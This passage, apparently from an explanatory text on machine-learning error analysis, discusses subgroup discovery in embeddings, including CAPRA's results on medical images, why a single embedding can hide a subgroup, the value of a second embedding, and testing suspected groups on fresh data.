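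Li and colleagues tested CAPRA on retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays, and used a separate set of retinal photographs from handheld cameras as an external check. They gave CAPRA's groups to five training methods that try to raise a model's accuracy on its weakest group. Accuracy on that group rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. With the best method on retinal photographs, it rose from 66.9% to 79.0%. In the one exception, it fell from 77.7% to 74.5% with a method that already did well on chest X-rays.

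These gains show that the predicted groups help with training. For an analyst who wants to detect failures, it matters more whether the groups match the real ones:

| | Retina | Skin | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the real groups: CAPRA | 83.3% | 81.7% | 70.5% |
| Agreement: clusters based on images alone | 37.6% | 29.1% | 72.2% |
| Agreement: clusters based on explanation maps | 37.4% | 27.8% | 84.2% |
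| Performance gap between real groups, in points | 4.9 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| Performance gap between CAPRA's groups, in points | 19.0 | 10.8 | 22.5 |

Explanation maps mark the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. CAPRA matched the real groups much better than the two competing methods did on retinal and skin images. This is expected because CAPRA learned to predict the same traits that the researchers used to judge it. On chest X-rays, where the trait was the direction of the X-ray beam, both competing methods matched the real groups better than CAPRA did.

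The last two rows are more worrying because CAPRA's gap was almost four times the real one on retinal photographs and less than a third of it on skin lesions. Its groups can therefore suggest where to look, but they do not reliably show how much worse a model does there.

CAPRA needs little metadata. On retinal photographs, most of the improvement came when the labelled share rose from 2% to 5%. CAPRA's main limit is that somebody has to choose the traits in advance, so it could recover a missing age field but would not find a failure caused by a trait nobody had thought of.

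### When the embedding hides the subgroup

A search for unknown subgroups usually relies on an embedding. If an analyst testing for representation mismatch searches the same embedding they suspect is wrong, the argument becomes circular.

Suppose 220 of the hospital's reports have practically the same vector: 180 storage faults, 20 double doses involving children and 20 double doses involving adults. Nearly all other double doses involving adults lie elsewhere, in the right place. The embedding has failed for children, but clustering the vectors can't separate these 220 reports from one another.

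Adding labels helps only partly. All 220 reports have the implied label "storage fault", so the pharmacist's labels separate the 40 double doses from the 180 storage faults. But the 40 double doses all have the same z, y and ŷ, so any clustering rule that uses only these three inputs has to treat them alike. The pharmacist would receive a group of errors in which half the reports concern children and half concern adults.

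A pharmacist who reads the 40 reports might still notice the high share of children, because the text contains information that the vector has lost. Such a pattern is harder to notice if the subgroup is smaller or the trait is less obvious. If the hospital's labels were as coarse as "incident involving a drug", the 40 errors would disappear, because y and ŷ would be the same.

The search would, however, easily find the children's double doses if they formed a tight cluster far from the adults'. Subgroup discovery is therefore better at finding groups that an embedding wrongly separates than groups it wrongly merges with their surroundings. It also has trouble with scattered groups, because twenty reports spread evenly over ten clusters would add only two to each.

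### What a second embedding can add

A second embedding helps if it separates reports that the first one merges. In the example, it might place the 20 children's reports together because they mention body weight or a parent. The search would then find a cluster of 20 reports that are all misplaced, rather than a group of 200 in which only 10% are.

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured this benefit on photographs. Clustering embeddings from a separate model, instead of the tested model's own internal vectors, raised the share of correct items in the top ten by nearly 15 percentage points. CLIP did as well in this comparison as BiT, which was trained on images alone.

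A second embedding helped much less when the tested model had learned to rely on an irrelevant trait. A model that uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs has to represent the drains, so the problem can be detected from its own vectors. A second embedding is most useful when the first no longer contains information about the trait or represents it only weakly.

The groups found also depend on the second embedding. Bissoto and colleagues repeated their search with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text. The range of accuracy was similar, but four of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none for ordinary CLIP. The BiomedCLIP search also found a group of older patients, but it missed the association with body mass index found with CLIP. Running both searches would have covered more traits than either alone.

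Two embeddings can miss the same information, for example if both models cut off long reports before the line that gives the patient's age. Models trained on similar data may also represent the same rare groups poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on web data may reflect social biases, and ask whether the search would then be less likely to find failures in underrepresented groups. If two pathology models both group images by medical centre, the resulting clusters could mostly reflect staining.

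The analyst can check how many nearest neighbours the two embeddings have in common. If they share almost all of them, the second search will probably add little. If they share few, it is more likely to find something new, though both embeddings could still have lost the same trait. Simple features such as word counts, report length and time of day are useful alternatives because they do not come from a neural network.

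### Checking a suspected group on fresh data

The analyst has to test a discovered cluster on new reports, as with a suspected group already on record, because the search selected the cluster for its errors. A test of whether the embedding fails on night reports must include those it places correctly. The cluster's description must not mention the error, because "night reports with the wrong neighbour" would have a mismatch rate of 100% for any embedding.

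Finding every report with a given trait can be difficult when nobody recorded that trait. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, use a language model for this. The analyst writes a criterion, and the model classifies each item by whether it fits. In their example, a search for the words "muslim" and "islam" in online comments misses related comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Similarly, a search for "child" would miss a report about "a 4-year-old".

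The language model can make systematic mistakes too. If it recognises children's reports only when they include an age, the test will leave out the rest. The pharmacist should also read a few of the reports that the model rejected.

The next step is to draw a random sample from the complete group. As with the surgical ward, about 30 reports are usually enough to reveal a severe failure. In the night-shift example, about three of the 30 would be mismatches, the same rate as during the day, so the hypothesis would fail.

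Because people often describe the same cluster differently, it makes sense to collect descriptions from two or three people and test each one. Fifteen clusters with three descriptions each would give up to 45 tests, so the analyst has to correct for multiple testing, as with recorded groups.

*VISLIX* (2025) describes a tool for examining image models. One of its design requirements is that users can interactively check groups they define. Johnson and colleagues suggest that such tools should also show users examples that contradict their hypothesis. For the pharmacist, these would be night reports with the right neighbours. They might reveal that the misplaced reports all came from one ward, an explanation the pharmacist could then test on another fresh sample.
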